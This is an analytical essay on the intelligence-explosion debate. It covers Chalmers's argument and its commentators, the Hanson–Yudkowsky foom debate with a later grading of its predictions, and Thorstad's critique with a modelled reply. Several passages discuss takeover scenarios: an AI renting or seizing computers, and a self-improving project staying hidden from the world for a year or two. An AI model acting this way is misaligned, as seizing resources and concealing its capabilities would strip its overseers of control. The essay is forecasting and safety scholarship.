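An audience member at Berkeley later gave Chalmers a good test of the reasoning behind the intelligence explosion. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" who is better at teaching than any existing teacher could produce even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Few people expect one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity may set a limit. Defenders of the intelligence explosion have to show that designing AI differs from teaching.

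### What the form asks of a critic

Anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. Chalmers wanted this structure to show opponents exactly what they had to deny, so that they could judge the cost of denying it. Some familiar objections fit into it as follows:

| Objection | What the critic is doing |
|---|---|
| The brain is not a machine | Rejecting one of the two arguments for premise 1 |
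| Nothing can be much more intelligent than people | Rejecting premise 2 or 3 |
| Each improvement is harder than the last | Rejecting premise 3 |
| Governments will ban it | Accepting the argument but expecting a defeater |

Some critics object that there is no single thing called intelligence, so Chalmers gives a version of the argument that does not depend on it. This version needs one ability that machines can use to improve that same ability, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if it brought no progress in science or warfare. A critic could accept what Chalmers says about programming and still deny that the other abilities would follow.

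A critic may doubt each premise of Chalmers's argument a little without rejecting any. As with the steps of a scenario, the probabilities multiply, so three premises at 80% each leave the conclusion with only about a 51% chance. Chalmers also leaves open how likely a defeater is, though he considers a lack of motivation, or active prevention, the most likely obstacle. His argument is therefore compatible with a forecast that superintelligence will probably never exist.

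### The commentaries and the count

At a party after a 2010 conference on consciousness, Chalmers and the editor Uziel Awret agreed that the paper would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In *Introduction* (2012), Awret says that he received enough invited and submitted commentaries to fill two issues. There were 26, including articles by nine philosophers and eight AI researchers. In his reply, Chalmers sorted them by their attitude to the singularity:

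| Position | Number | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity likely | about 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Leaning that way or sympathetic | about 11 | Including Bostrom and Shulman, Goertzel, and Yampolskiy |
| Mildly skeptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
| Outright skeptical | about 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

These add up to 25, because Chalmers did not classify the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. The totals don't show what philosophers or AI researchers in general believed, since the contributors were not a random sample. By Chalmers's count, only about 12 of the articles were mainly about whether AI or a singularity would happen. Others discussed questions such as whether a person could survive being copied into a computer.

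Chalmers found that three of the seven outright skeptics engaged with his arguments in detail: Drew McDermott, Selmer Bringsjord and Arkady Plotnitsky. Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, Francis Heylighen that it would lack a body, and Chris Nunn that it would lack a culture. Chalmers replied that developers could build these in, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings. Igor Aleksander thought that designing a superhuman machine would require complete knowledge of the human mind. Chalmers answered that learning or artificial evolution might not need it. Later progress in AI supports him on this point.

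The figure of three out of seven is Chalmers's judgment of his own critics, and Awret describes some of them more favorably. According to Awret, Greenfield and Heylighen reject specific steps of the argument from brain simulation, and Aleksander thought greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability, which is an objection to premise 3. So more than three skeptics may have disputed a specific part of the argument, even if they did not work through it in the way Chalmers wanted.

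### McDermott: do the gains run out?

McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote that the argument was unsound because a series of ever-smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition that requires each new machine in the series to be more intelligent than the last by at least δ, so the steps cannot shrink toward zero.

Chalmers is right about the logic, but defining a series of equal steps does not show that anyone can build it. If the gains shrink, some machine will eventually be unable to create a successor that is δ more intelligent, and the series will stop. McDermott's objection was serious, but he should have aimed it at the claim that every machine would have a suitable successor. Chalmers accepts that people can question this claim and says he has no knockdown argument for it. Because of a miscommunication, the journal printed a faulty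 draft of McDermott's article, so it may not have presented his best case.

McDermott added that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers has the stronger argument on this point, because his second premise requires only a small improvement beyond human level, after which he expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods.

Chalmers also argued that speed and numbers might be enough even if intelligence had a ceiling. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. More's 1998 objection applies here, because the project had to build factories and produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would have shortened only part of that work.

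### Bringsjord: can a computer create something beyond itself?

Bringsjord, a philosopher, based his objection on the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can follow any step-by-step procedure, but no such machine can solve every problem. As Chalmers describes it, Bringsjord's main argument was that a system at the level of a Turing machine can never create one above that level. If so, ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence, and at least one of the premises had to be false. Bringsjord also argued that humans are above the Turing level, so AI could not even match them.

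Chalmers clearly has the stronger argument in this exchange. Intelligence varies enormously among systems at the same level of computation. If people are at the Turing level, so are mice and apes, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the top of the range. Similarly, a chess program that loses to a child and one that beats the world champion can run on the same computer.

If people can do more than Turing-level computation, some physical process in the brain must make that possible, and engineers might be able to use it too. A computer limited to Turing-level computation could also direct the construction of a device that exceeds that limit. Bringsjord would have needed to show that superintelligence requires more than Turing-level computation, and that nobody could build a machine capable of it.

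Bringsjord also got around Chalmers's format by trying to prove that the conclusion was impossible, which let him say that some premise was false without choosing one.

### Hanson: is the conclusion too weak?

According to Awret, Hanson accepted all three premises but thought long-run economic trends gave a better reason than Good's reasoning to expect human-level AI soon. He also objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that average IQ scores were already rising and culture was making whole societies more capable, and that these trends would lead to superintelligence anyway, given enough time.

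Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the time limit. IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and at that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today, but nothing as far above us as we are above mice. Hanson thought human communities had made a gain of that size over the past 100,000 years, but Chalmers saw no argument for expecting another one within centuries.

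Chalmers has the better argument about the intelligence of individuals, but Hanson's case is stronger for societies, whose abilities can grow much faster than IQ scores. An economy that doubles every 20 years grows about 33,000-fold in 300 years. This doesn't prove Hanson right, because economic output is not intelligence, but it shows a drawback of the generous time limit. Ordinary growth could also transform the world over several centuries, so a critic can accept Chalmers's conclusion without expecting anything as sudden as Good's intelligence explosion.

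### An argument that changed, and one that nobody tested

The symposium did lead Chalmers to change his case. Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined a weakness in his argument from evolution. Only intelligent beings can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so they would find that evolution had succeeded on their planet even if it had succeeded on only one planet in a trillion. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this problem, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses. Because of this problem and the complexity of evolution, which Plotnitsky had raised, Chalmers decided to rely mainly on brain simulation. He still took the argument from evolution seriously but gave it a secondary role.

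The two symposia produced few forecasts that anyone could grade. Chalmers counted how many contributors thought a singularity likely, but not when they expected it or how confident they were. Jürgen Schmidhuber said that AI research was nearly there, citing his designs for programs that rewrite themselves. Chalmers said that he would like to see evidence that such programs could lead to an intelligence explosion within the next century. He could have asked for a date and a milestone that could be measured sooner.

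Chalmers's long time limits protected him from several objections but also made his argument almost impossible to test. In reply to Plotnitsky, he allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections. He added another century for the remaining details of the brain and one more for the body and its surroundings, which takes the deadline to about 2300.

Chalmers's personal forecasts were more useful. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. The first forecast now looks doubtful, and people can grade it in 2040 if they agree on what counts as human-level.

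The biggest omission was the proportionality thesis. Chalmers called it a "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on it, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. Hanson's 1998 example of chip design is directly relevant, because engineers with better tools kept chips improving at about the same rate. This suggests that gains in design ability can go into keeping up with harder problems. But one industry can't settle the question, and in 2012 there were no AI systems doing AI research to study. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad later made such growth assumptions the center of his case against Chalmers.

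## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on fast AI takeoff

In 1998, Robin Hanson tried and failed to get Vernor Vinge to defend a definite view of how fast superintelligence would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky did defend one in November and December 2008, when he and Hanson argued on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared, about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. A 2023 review of their testable predictions put Hanson slightly ahead. Later events fit his expectation that competing projects would stay close together, but don't settle the main question of what happens once AI can do AI research by itself.

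### A shared starting point

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a transcript of a 2011 live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and a technical report by Yudkowsky. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, steep rise in an AI's abilities.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would probably appear within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson thought the first such machines would be emulations, detailed copies of human brains running on computers. Yudkowsky expected programmers to build AI directly, but neither was sure. According to Hanson, they disagreed most about the chance that one hand-coded AI would change "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below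 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander, who followed the debate as it happened, describes Hanson's AI revolution as gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with each invention leading to others over decades or centuries. This captures how Hanson thought progress accumulates but understates its speed. From past jumps in growth, Hanson estimated that the next one would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month, instead of about every 16 years. An economy that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson put the chance that the pattern would break down at between a quarter and a half. Hanson and Yudkowsky both took explosive growth seriously, and they disagreed mainly about whether it could be confined to a single project.

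### Yudkowsky's case for one runaway project

Yudkowsky expected an AI to become far more capable than anything else on Earth within weeks or even hours. His main reason was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns the algorithms it thinks with. People invented writing and science without being able to redesign their brains, but an AI could rewrite its own algorithms, and the improved version could then do the next rewrite.

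Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. If the owner of a bond spends each payment, total income grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with the payments, income depends on what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. Human knowledge had already grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same, and he expected steeper growth once the brains improved too.

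Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could calculate the curve of an AI's self-improvement, but he expected it either to die out or to accelerate explosively, depending on whether *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers, was above 1. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more and grows if it leads to 1.0006. He placed Eurisko, a 1980s program that modified its own rules, well below the threshold because it made a few improvements and then stalled. He thought steady progress at a pace people could follow was unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

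Yudkowsky took his evidence about returns from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans have science and chimpanzees don't. The evolution of human ancestors also showed no sign of slowing down as their brains improved. He concluded that better designs had stayed easy to find at least up to the human level, and that design mattered far more than size. He guessed that a mind as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, though he admitted there were "no real numbers behind it". If he was right, a small team with the right insights could build such a mind, which could then rent or seize more computers.

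A whole industry could also improve itself recursively, so Yudkowsky needed a further argument for why one project would pull ahead. He argued that most of a project's improvements would benefit only that project, because AIs could not easily trade what they had learned. Researchers in 2008 used so many incompatible designs that programs could rarely use one another's knowledge. Even if two AIs with the same design each formed a concept of an apple, he wrote, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language".

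### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to keep using its tools to improve those same tools, in private, until it can take over the world. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its computer tools to build better ones, and he foresaw much of what such tools would look like. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that most tools need, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

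Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools had not changed their users' brains, and Yudkowsky thought changing the brain was the step that mattered.

Hanson thought an AI's architecture, or basic design, would matter less than its content, the many small pieces of knowledge it had accumulated. He also expected designs to converge. New technologies usually appear in many forms, then settle on standards that let competitors borrow from one another. If AI developed this way, the industry as a whole might grow very quickly, but it would be hard for one project to get far ahead.

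Hanson also distrusted the mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. In real economies, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the total usually still grows exponentially. A model that includes only two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns can easily produce growth that accelerates to infinity. David Thorstad later made diminishing returns central to a more formal version of this objection.

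Hanson argued that it is easy to invent concepts that seem to explain the past, so he would apply concepts to the distant future only if they had already proved useful on more familiar questions. He therefore relied on the economics of growth. Yudkowsky replied that past growth came from human brains running at a constant speed, so the old trends gave little guidance about a world in which machines did the thinking. He then asked what concepts, tested before humans existed, could have predicted human intelligence. Hanson conceded that observers at that time might not have had enough evidence to predict it well.

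This was one of the best exchanges in the debate. It showed that Hanson's rule may fail for the kind of unprecedented event they were discussing, but not that an untested concept would have worked better.

### Five predictions, graded

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), 1a3orn, a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, searched about 700 pages of the debate for predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared. Hanson and Yudkowsky had rarely attached probabilities to these predictions, so 1a3orn could not calculate Brier scores. 1a3orn instead asked whether later events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

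| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Cyc project a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first? | AI | Brain emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, on weak evidence |
| Will AI systems share knowledge easily? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
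| What matters most for progress? | Better algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |

Cyc is a huge database of facts, entered by hand in a form that a program can reason with. Hanson expected people running serious AI projects to want its contents. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English word in Cyc with a random symbol to see how much knowledge remained, and he expected almost none. Hanson replied, reasonably, that the same substitution would ruin a conversation between people. Even so, Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Today's leading AI systems learned from data and reached research-level mathematics without needing it. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind.

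Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would come before brain emulation looks even better than it did in 2023. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI can do much of the intellectual work that people do. In 2008 Hanson guessed that emulation would take two to six decades, which would put it between 2028 and 2068. Progress toward human-level AI would probably have to stall for emulation to come first.

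The verdict on sharing knowledge is more doubtful. 1a3orn cited the fact that AI researchers had largely settled on one neural network design, the transformer, and that developers often reuse parts of one network in another. They can even combine some networks by averaging the numbers inside them. But several readers would have given this point to Yudkowsky, noting that developers mostly train new models from scratch and that averaging works only for networks that shared an early stage of training.

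Another reader pointed out that hobbyists were improving small models by training them on answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. This practice is now common, and it largely avoids Yudkowsky's apple problem because one network can learn from what another writes about apples, even if the two represent apples in incompatible ways. Hanson was right that knowledge would spread, although much of it spreads through ordinary language rather than standard parts.

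The evidence has become stronger for Hanson's view that improvements would spread between projects. When the *AI 2027* team graded its scenario, it estimated that the leading company was at most two months ahead of its American rivals and about four months ahead of China's best models. The gaps may be small partly because the leading companies have similar amounts of money and hardware, which would keep them close even if they shared little.

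1a3orn gave the most weight to computing power. From 2012 to 2020, the amount used to train leading systems doubled about every six months, a 65,000-fold increase. Most of the improvement in results depended on it. One reader objected that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's research papers than from today's chips. Another noted that a trained language model can run on a laptop. Others answered that models that small were much worse than the best ones and could not keep learning.

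Leading developers still depend on enormous amounts of computing power, so Hanson's view was the better guide to how AI would advance. Yudkowsky has since said that AI needed this much because of researchers' limitations, not because computer science requires it. He may be right, since nobody knows how small a computer could run a human-level mind. But his view would have misled anyone trying to predict AI's progress over the past fourteen years.

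### How firm is the verdict?

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and thought reasonable readings ranged from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The three-to-two count depends on treating the two questions about sharing as separate. 1a3orn acknowledged that they are closely related, and counting them as one would make the score two each.

Some readers also thought 1a3orn had been too generous to Hanson. In 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematically inspired design, which is fairly close to how developers now build language models. But he also said that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humanity already knew, and these models are trained largely on human writing.

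Yudkowsky did no better on this point. He criticized a plan to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. He listed this among the ways people convinced themselves they could build AI without understanding intelligence, though he allowed that such beliefs might turn out to be true. Developers have since made great progress with roughly this method and still don't understand well how the resulting systems work.

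1a3orn left two other disputes unscored. One was about how much AI would need human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. The success of language models since then supports Hanson's view of how to build a general system, but it doesn't show that human knowledge limits what such a system can discover.

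The other was whether a few big insights or many small ones separated the AI of 2008 from human-level AI. 1a3orn leaned toward Hanson, but thought the answer depended on how one read the two men's claims. A later reader of the review was harsher about predictions like these, writing that a prediction might have been astrology all along if people still argue about whether it came true after its time has passed.

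### What the score leaves open

The five graded questions are about the period before human-level AI, but the main dispute is about what comes after. The most useful passage on that dispute is probably Yudkowsky's list of the outcomes his theory did and didn't allow. He thought it possible but unlikely that programmers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability without the AI contributing much to its own improvement. He said this outcome would count against him to some degree, and it is roughly what has happened so far.

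Yudkowsky also expected that programmers would not be able to push an AI somewhat beyond the level of a very smart human without it coming to understand its own workings and setting off an intelligence explosion. If AI becomes better than the best researchers at designing AI and then improves only steadily for years, he will have been wrong by his own standard.

Some evidence also counts against Hanson's expectations. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to predict a large population of specialized AIs, none of which could do everything a person can, though he warned that he might be mistaken. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to replace a biologist would also be able to learn many other jobs. Leading AI systems are indeed general-purpose, and the same model can write software, translate and prove theorems. This makes it easier to imagine one project leading in everything at once.

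AI now helps improve AI, but estimates of the speedup range from almost nothing to fourfold, and none gives the value of *k*. Even a fourfold speedup could fade if the improvements it produced did little to speed up the next round.

People who say that recursive self-improvement has begun may not mean what Yudkowsky meant. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted to reserve it for an AI that rewrites its own algorithms. He thought that applying it to all human progress hid the difference that mattered most. Self-improvement in the broad sense is compatible with Hanson's view, since an entire industry can take part in it.

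The small gaps between today's leading companies are also weak evidence about a period of much faster progress. If AI's abilities double once a year, a four-month lead makes a project about 1.26 times as capable as its rival. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as capable.

Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky said his argument did not depend on a takeoff as short as a week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson replied that the world might notice the AI after one year and have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Secrecy would probably be harder for today's leading developers, which are large and closely watched companies, than for the small, unnoticed project Yudkowsky had in mind.

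If no single project ever takes off in this way, a forecast of 10% will score almost as well as one of 1%. Their Brier scores would be 0.01 and 0.0001, both excellent. Yudkowsky's arguments suggest that he thought a local takeoff was much more likely than 10% once AI could improve itself. If he had stated a probability for that case, the eventual result would be more informative.

### Why neither persuaded the other

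Hanson and Yudkowsky both believed that two rational people should not knowingly go on disagreeing, because each should treat the other's opinion as evidence. They went on disagreeing, but they identified a crux. Hanson concluded that their disagreement came down to how powerful architecture was and how quickly a team could find many big insights about it. Yudkowsky spent a day asking himself why he believed that AI depended on a few such insights.

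Yudkowsky's next post stressed how slow neurons are and how badly evolution had designed the brain. Hanson replied that these flaws suggested better designs existed but did not show how quickly anyone could find them. He compared himself to a woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. Hanson was right about the logic, but Yudkowsky said he had never meant the passage to show how quickly better designs could be found.

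Hanson also misunderstood how much growth Yudkowsky was predicting. On December 10, four weeks into the debate, Hanson took him to be predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he expected people to spend years bringing an AI to a critical point, after which it would need two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to develop advanced nanotechnology.

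Three days earlier, Hanson had imagined twenty successive insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, and dismissed the resulting millionfold gain as "nowhere near enough". That gain is six orders of magnitude, the top of Yudkowsky's range. If they were measuring roughly the same thing, a gain that Hanson considered far too small would have been enough for Yudkowsky. They could have discovered this in the first week if each had written down how large a gain he had in mind.

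The format made such mistakes harder to catch. Hanson complained that long daily posts were a bad way to clarify what someone meant. Yudkowsky spent weeks on background and did not publish a plain list of his positions until December 11. The two also used up several exchanges on whether a plan to build an AI that would take over the world amounted to declaring war on everyone else.

More fundamentally, they disagreed about what counted as evidence. Hanson gave little weight to Yudkowsky's concepts because they had no record of successful predictions, while Yudkowsky gave little weight to Hanson's trends because they came from a world in which humans did all the thinking. The exchange did help break the problem into parts. Yudkowsky's *New report*, an outline of his 2013 technical report, treats whether a takeoff would happen in one project or across the whole economy as a separate question.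 It also calls the minimum conditions for starting a takeoff a "great open uncertainty".

1a3orn thinks the results support Hanson's rule about relying on tested concepts. Hanson used economics to predict that designs would converge and improvements would spread, and those predictions did well, while Yudkowsky's reasoning from evolution led him to underrate computing power. The support is modest at best, because Hanson also used trend projections to predict that emulation would come first.

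During the debate, Hanson commented on a list of Ray Kurzweil's predictions. He said that scoring forecasts properly requires a probability for each one and someone else's forecasts of the same events. He and Yudkowsky could have supplied both, but for most of what they argued about, neither gave a probability.

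## David Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis, and a reply

Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that each improvement to an AI may be harder than the last, which could prevent an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad made this objection central to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which the peer-reviewed journal *Philosophical Studies* published in 2024. Thorstad states exactly which claim he rejects, so its defenders know what they would have to show. A reply co-written by Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, defends a weaker claim and also offers data to support the one Thorstad rejects. The data favor an explosion but are too uncertain to settle the question.

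### The claim Thorstad rejects

Thorstad says a singularity hypothesis must specify what grows, how fast, and with what result. In his version, the general intelligence of self-improving AI grows at an accelerating rate until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and controls humanity's future. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. Most earlier critics had attacked one of those two points.

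Even exponential growth is often too slow for what defenders of the hypothesis expect. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most authors therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

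The singularity hypothesis also requires the growth to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model extended the trend to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. In an online discussion of his paper, Thorstad said that a short burst of accelerating growth in AI could likewise produce an impressive result that falls far short of a break in history. A defender of the hypothesis could instead propose that AI reaches superintelligence in one or a few sudden leaps, but Thorstad thinks this claim is harder to support and abandons the usual argument from repeated self-improvement.

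If AI became ten times as capable within a year and then leveled off, the world might change enormously, but under this definition that would not refute Thorstad's claim. He calls the hypothesis improbable and says its falsity "should be uncontroversial", but he gives no probability that anyone could later score.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict a singularity. He thinks sustained hyperbolic growth is so unusual that people should consider it unlikely until they have very strong evidence for it, and that showing it is physically possible is not enough. This is a reasonable starting point, but it adds no evidence about AI. Someone who thinks self-improving machines have no close precedent may also doubt that we can judge how unlikely the hypothesis is from past growth processes.

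His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

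Moore's law has followed the same pattern. Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at about the same rate only because companies put in vastly more people and money. Hanson had also used chips as his example but gave no figure.

Thorstad accepts that AI could avoid one cause of falling research productivity, which is that people struggle to master a growing body of knowledge. But he thinks the main cause is that the problems themselves get harder, and replacing human researchers with AI would not change that. He also acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns, so the disagreement is about how quickly returns diminish.

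Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. Suppose a research process takes ten months, and AI reduces nine of them to almost nothing but cannot shorten the tenth. The process becomes at most ten times as fast, however clever the AI is. Thorstad expects steps such as mining materials, building factories and supplying electricity to be hard to speed up. He adds that mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on some basic algorithms for so long that there may be little room left for improvement.

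Thorstad also expects growth to run into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Theodore Modis had earlier made a similar argument against Ray Kurzweil. Both arguments show that growth must end, but not where. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts Thorstad's point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, but says that nobody knows when such obstacles will start to slow AI research done by AI.

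The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent over those fifty years, a claim that Thorstad doubts is meaningful.

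This is a strong objection to treating hardware growth as growth in intelligence, but whether growth is linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. On the usual chess rating scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad does not say which scale better measures intelligence, and defenders of the singularity rarely do either.

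### His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

David Chalmers's argument depends on his proportionality thesis, which links gains in intelligence to gains in design ability. Thorstad replies that Chalmers's main evidence, the contrast between Alan Turing and an average person, is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. That observation can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

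Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate his argument in terms of design ability alone, but then the Turing example fails for two reasons. Turing's achievement suggests that his design ability was far above average, and the machines he designed had no obvious ability to design anything. Thorstad's argument is clearly stronger here, though it shows only that the thesis lacks support, not that it is false.

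Bostrom had offered more detail. He divided the problem into two quantities:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into improving an AI. Recalcitrance is how much of that work it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Intelligence grows explosively if optimization power rises while recalcitrance stays low or falls.

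Thorstad thinks several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are plausible but insufficient. Engineers might quickly find ways to run the first emulated brain faster, or an AI might improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, but Thorstad argues that neither is a reason to expect gains of many orders of magnitude. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, which Thorstad considers a restatement of the hypothesis rather than evidence for it.

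Thorstad's most technical objection is to Bostrom's use of Moore's law. Bostrom supposed that AI's ability had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If so, recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) falls in inverse proportion to ability, and an AI that did its own research would improve hyperbolically. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, because the effort needed for each doubling of hardware grew eighteenfold, and that improving hardware is not the same as improving intelligence.

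The eighteenfold increase weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests, because it is an increase in effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance is effort per unit added. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The last doubling took eighteen times as much effort as the first but added about a million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 50,000-fold. If Bostrom's formula applied to hardware, correcting his assumption about effort would make recalcitrance fall slightly more slowly, and growth would still be hyperbolic. Thorstad's objection therefore depends almost entirely on his other point, that gains in hardware do not produce equal gains in intelligence.

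### A weaker hypothesis

*Rebooting the Singularity*, the reply that Davidson co-wrote, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. Both predict a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research, but the strong version makes the demanding growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks. The reply concedes that the weak version has much better arguments for it and faces less serious objections, and argues that it is nearly as worrying for people concerned with AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still change AI's abilities dangerously fast.

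Thorstad argued that without the singularity hypothesis, it is harder to show that AI threatens humanity's existence. Slower progress would give rivals time to catch up and governments time to react. Less powerful AI may be unable to cause such a catastrophe. And if the danger is far away, people might do better to wait until they know more.

The weak version works quite well as a reply to the points about time, because even a short burst of progress could outpace governments. It works less well as a reply to the point about power, because a growth rate alone doesn't establish that AI at the end of the burst could do irreversible harm to the whole of humanity.

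*Rebooting the Singularity* also defends the strong version. It accepts that ideas become harder to find, and its model accounts for this, but it rejects the conclusion that progress must slow down. If AI does the research, each improvement in AI also increases the supply of research. Progress speeds up if that supply grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### How much research a doubling takes

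The key quantity is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cumulative effort is all the research that people and AI have done so far. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power, so doubling it lets a company run twice as many equally capable AI researchers on the same chips.

Doubling efficiency takes 1/*r* doublings of cumulative research effort, which multiplies that effort by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

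If *r* is 1.25, this factor is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If *r* is 0.8, the factor is 2^0.25, or about 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% longer. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts the dividing line at *r* = 1, above which growth is hyperbolic, assuming that AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed.

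Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long as the last | 4 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 6 months |
| 1 | the same time | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months |

The bottom row illustrates the weak hypothesis and shows that the initial speed of progress can matter as much as whether it accelerates. Progress slows from the start, so there is no intelligence explosion in Thorstad's sense, yet software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about two years.

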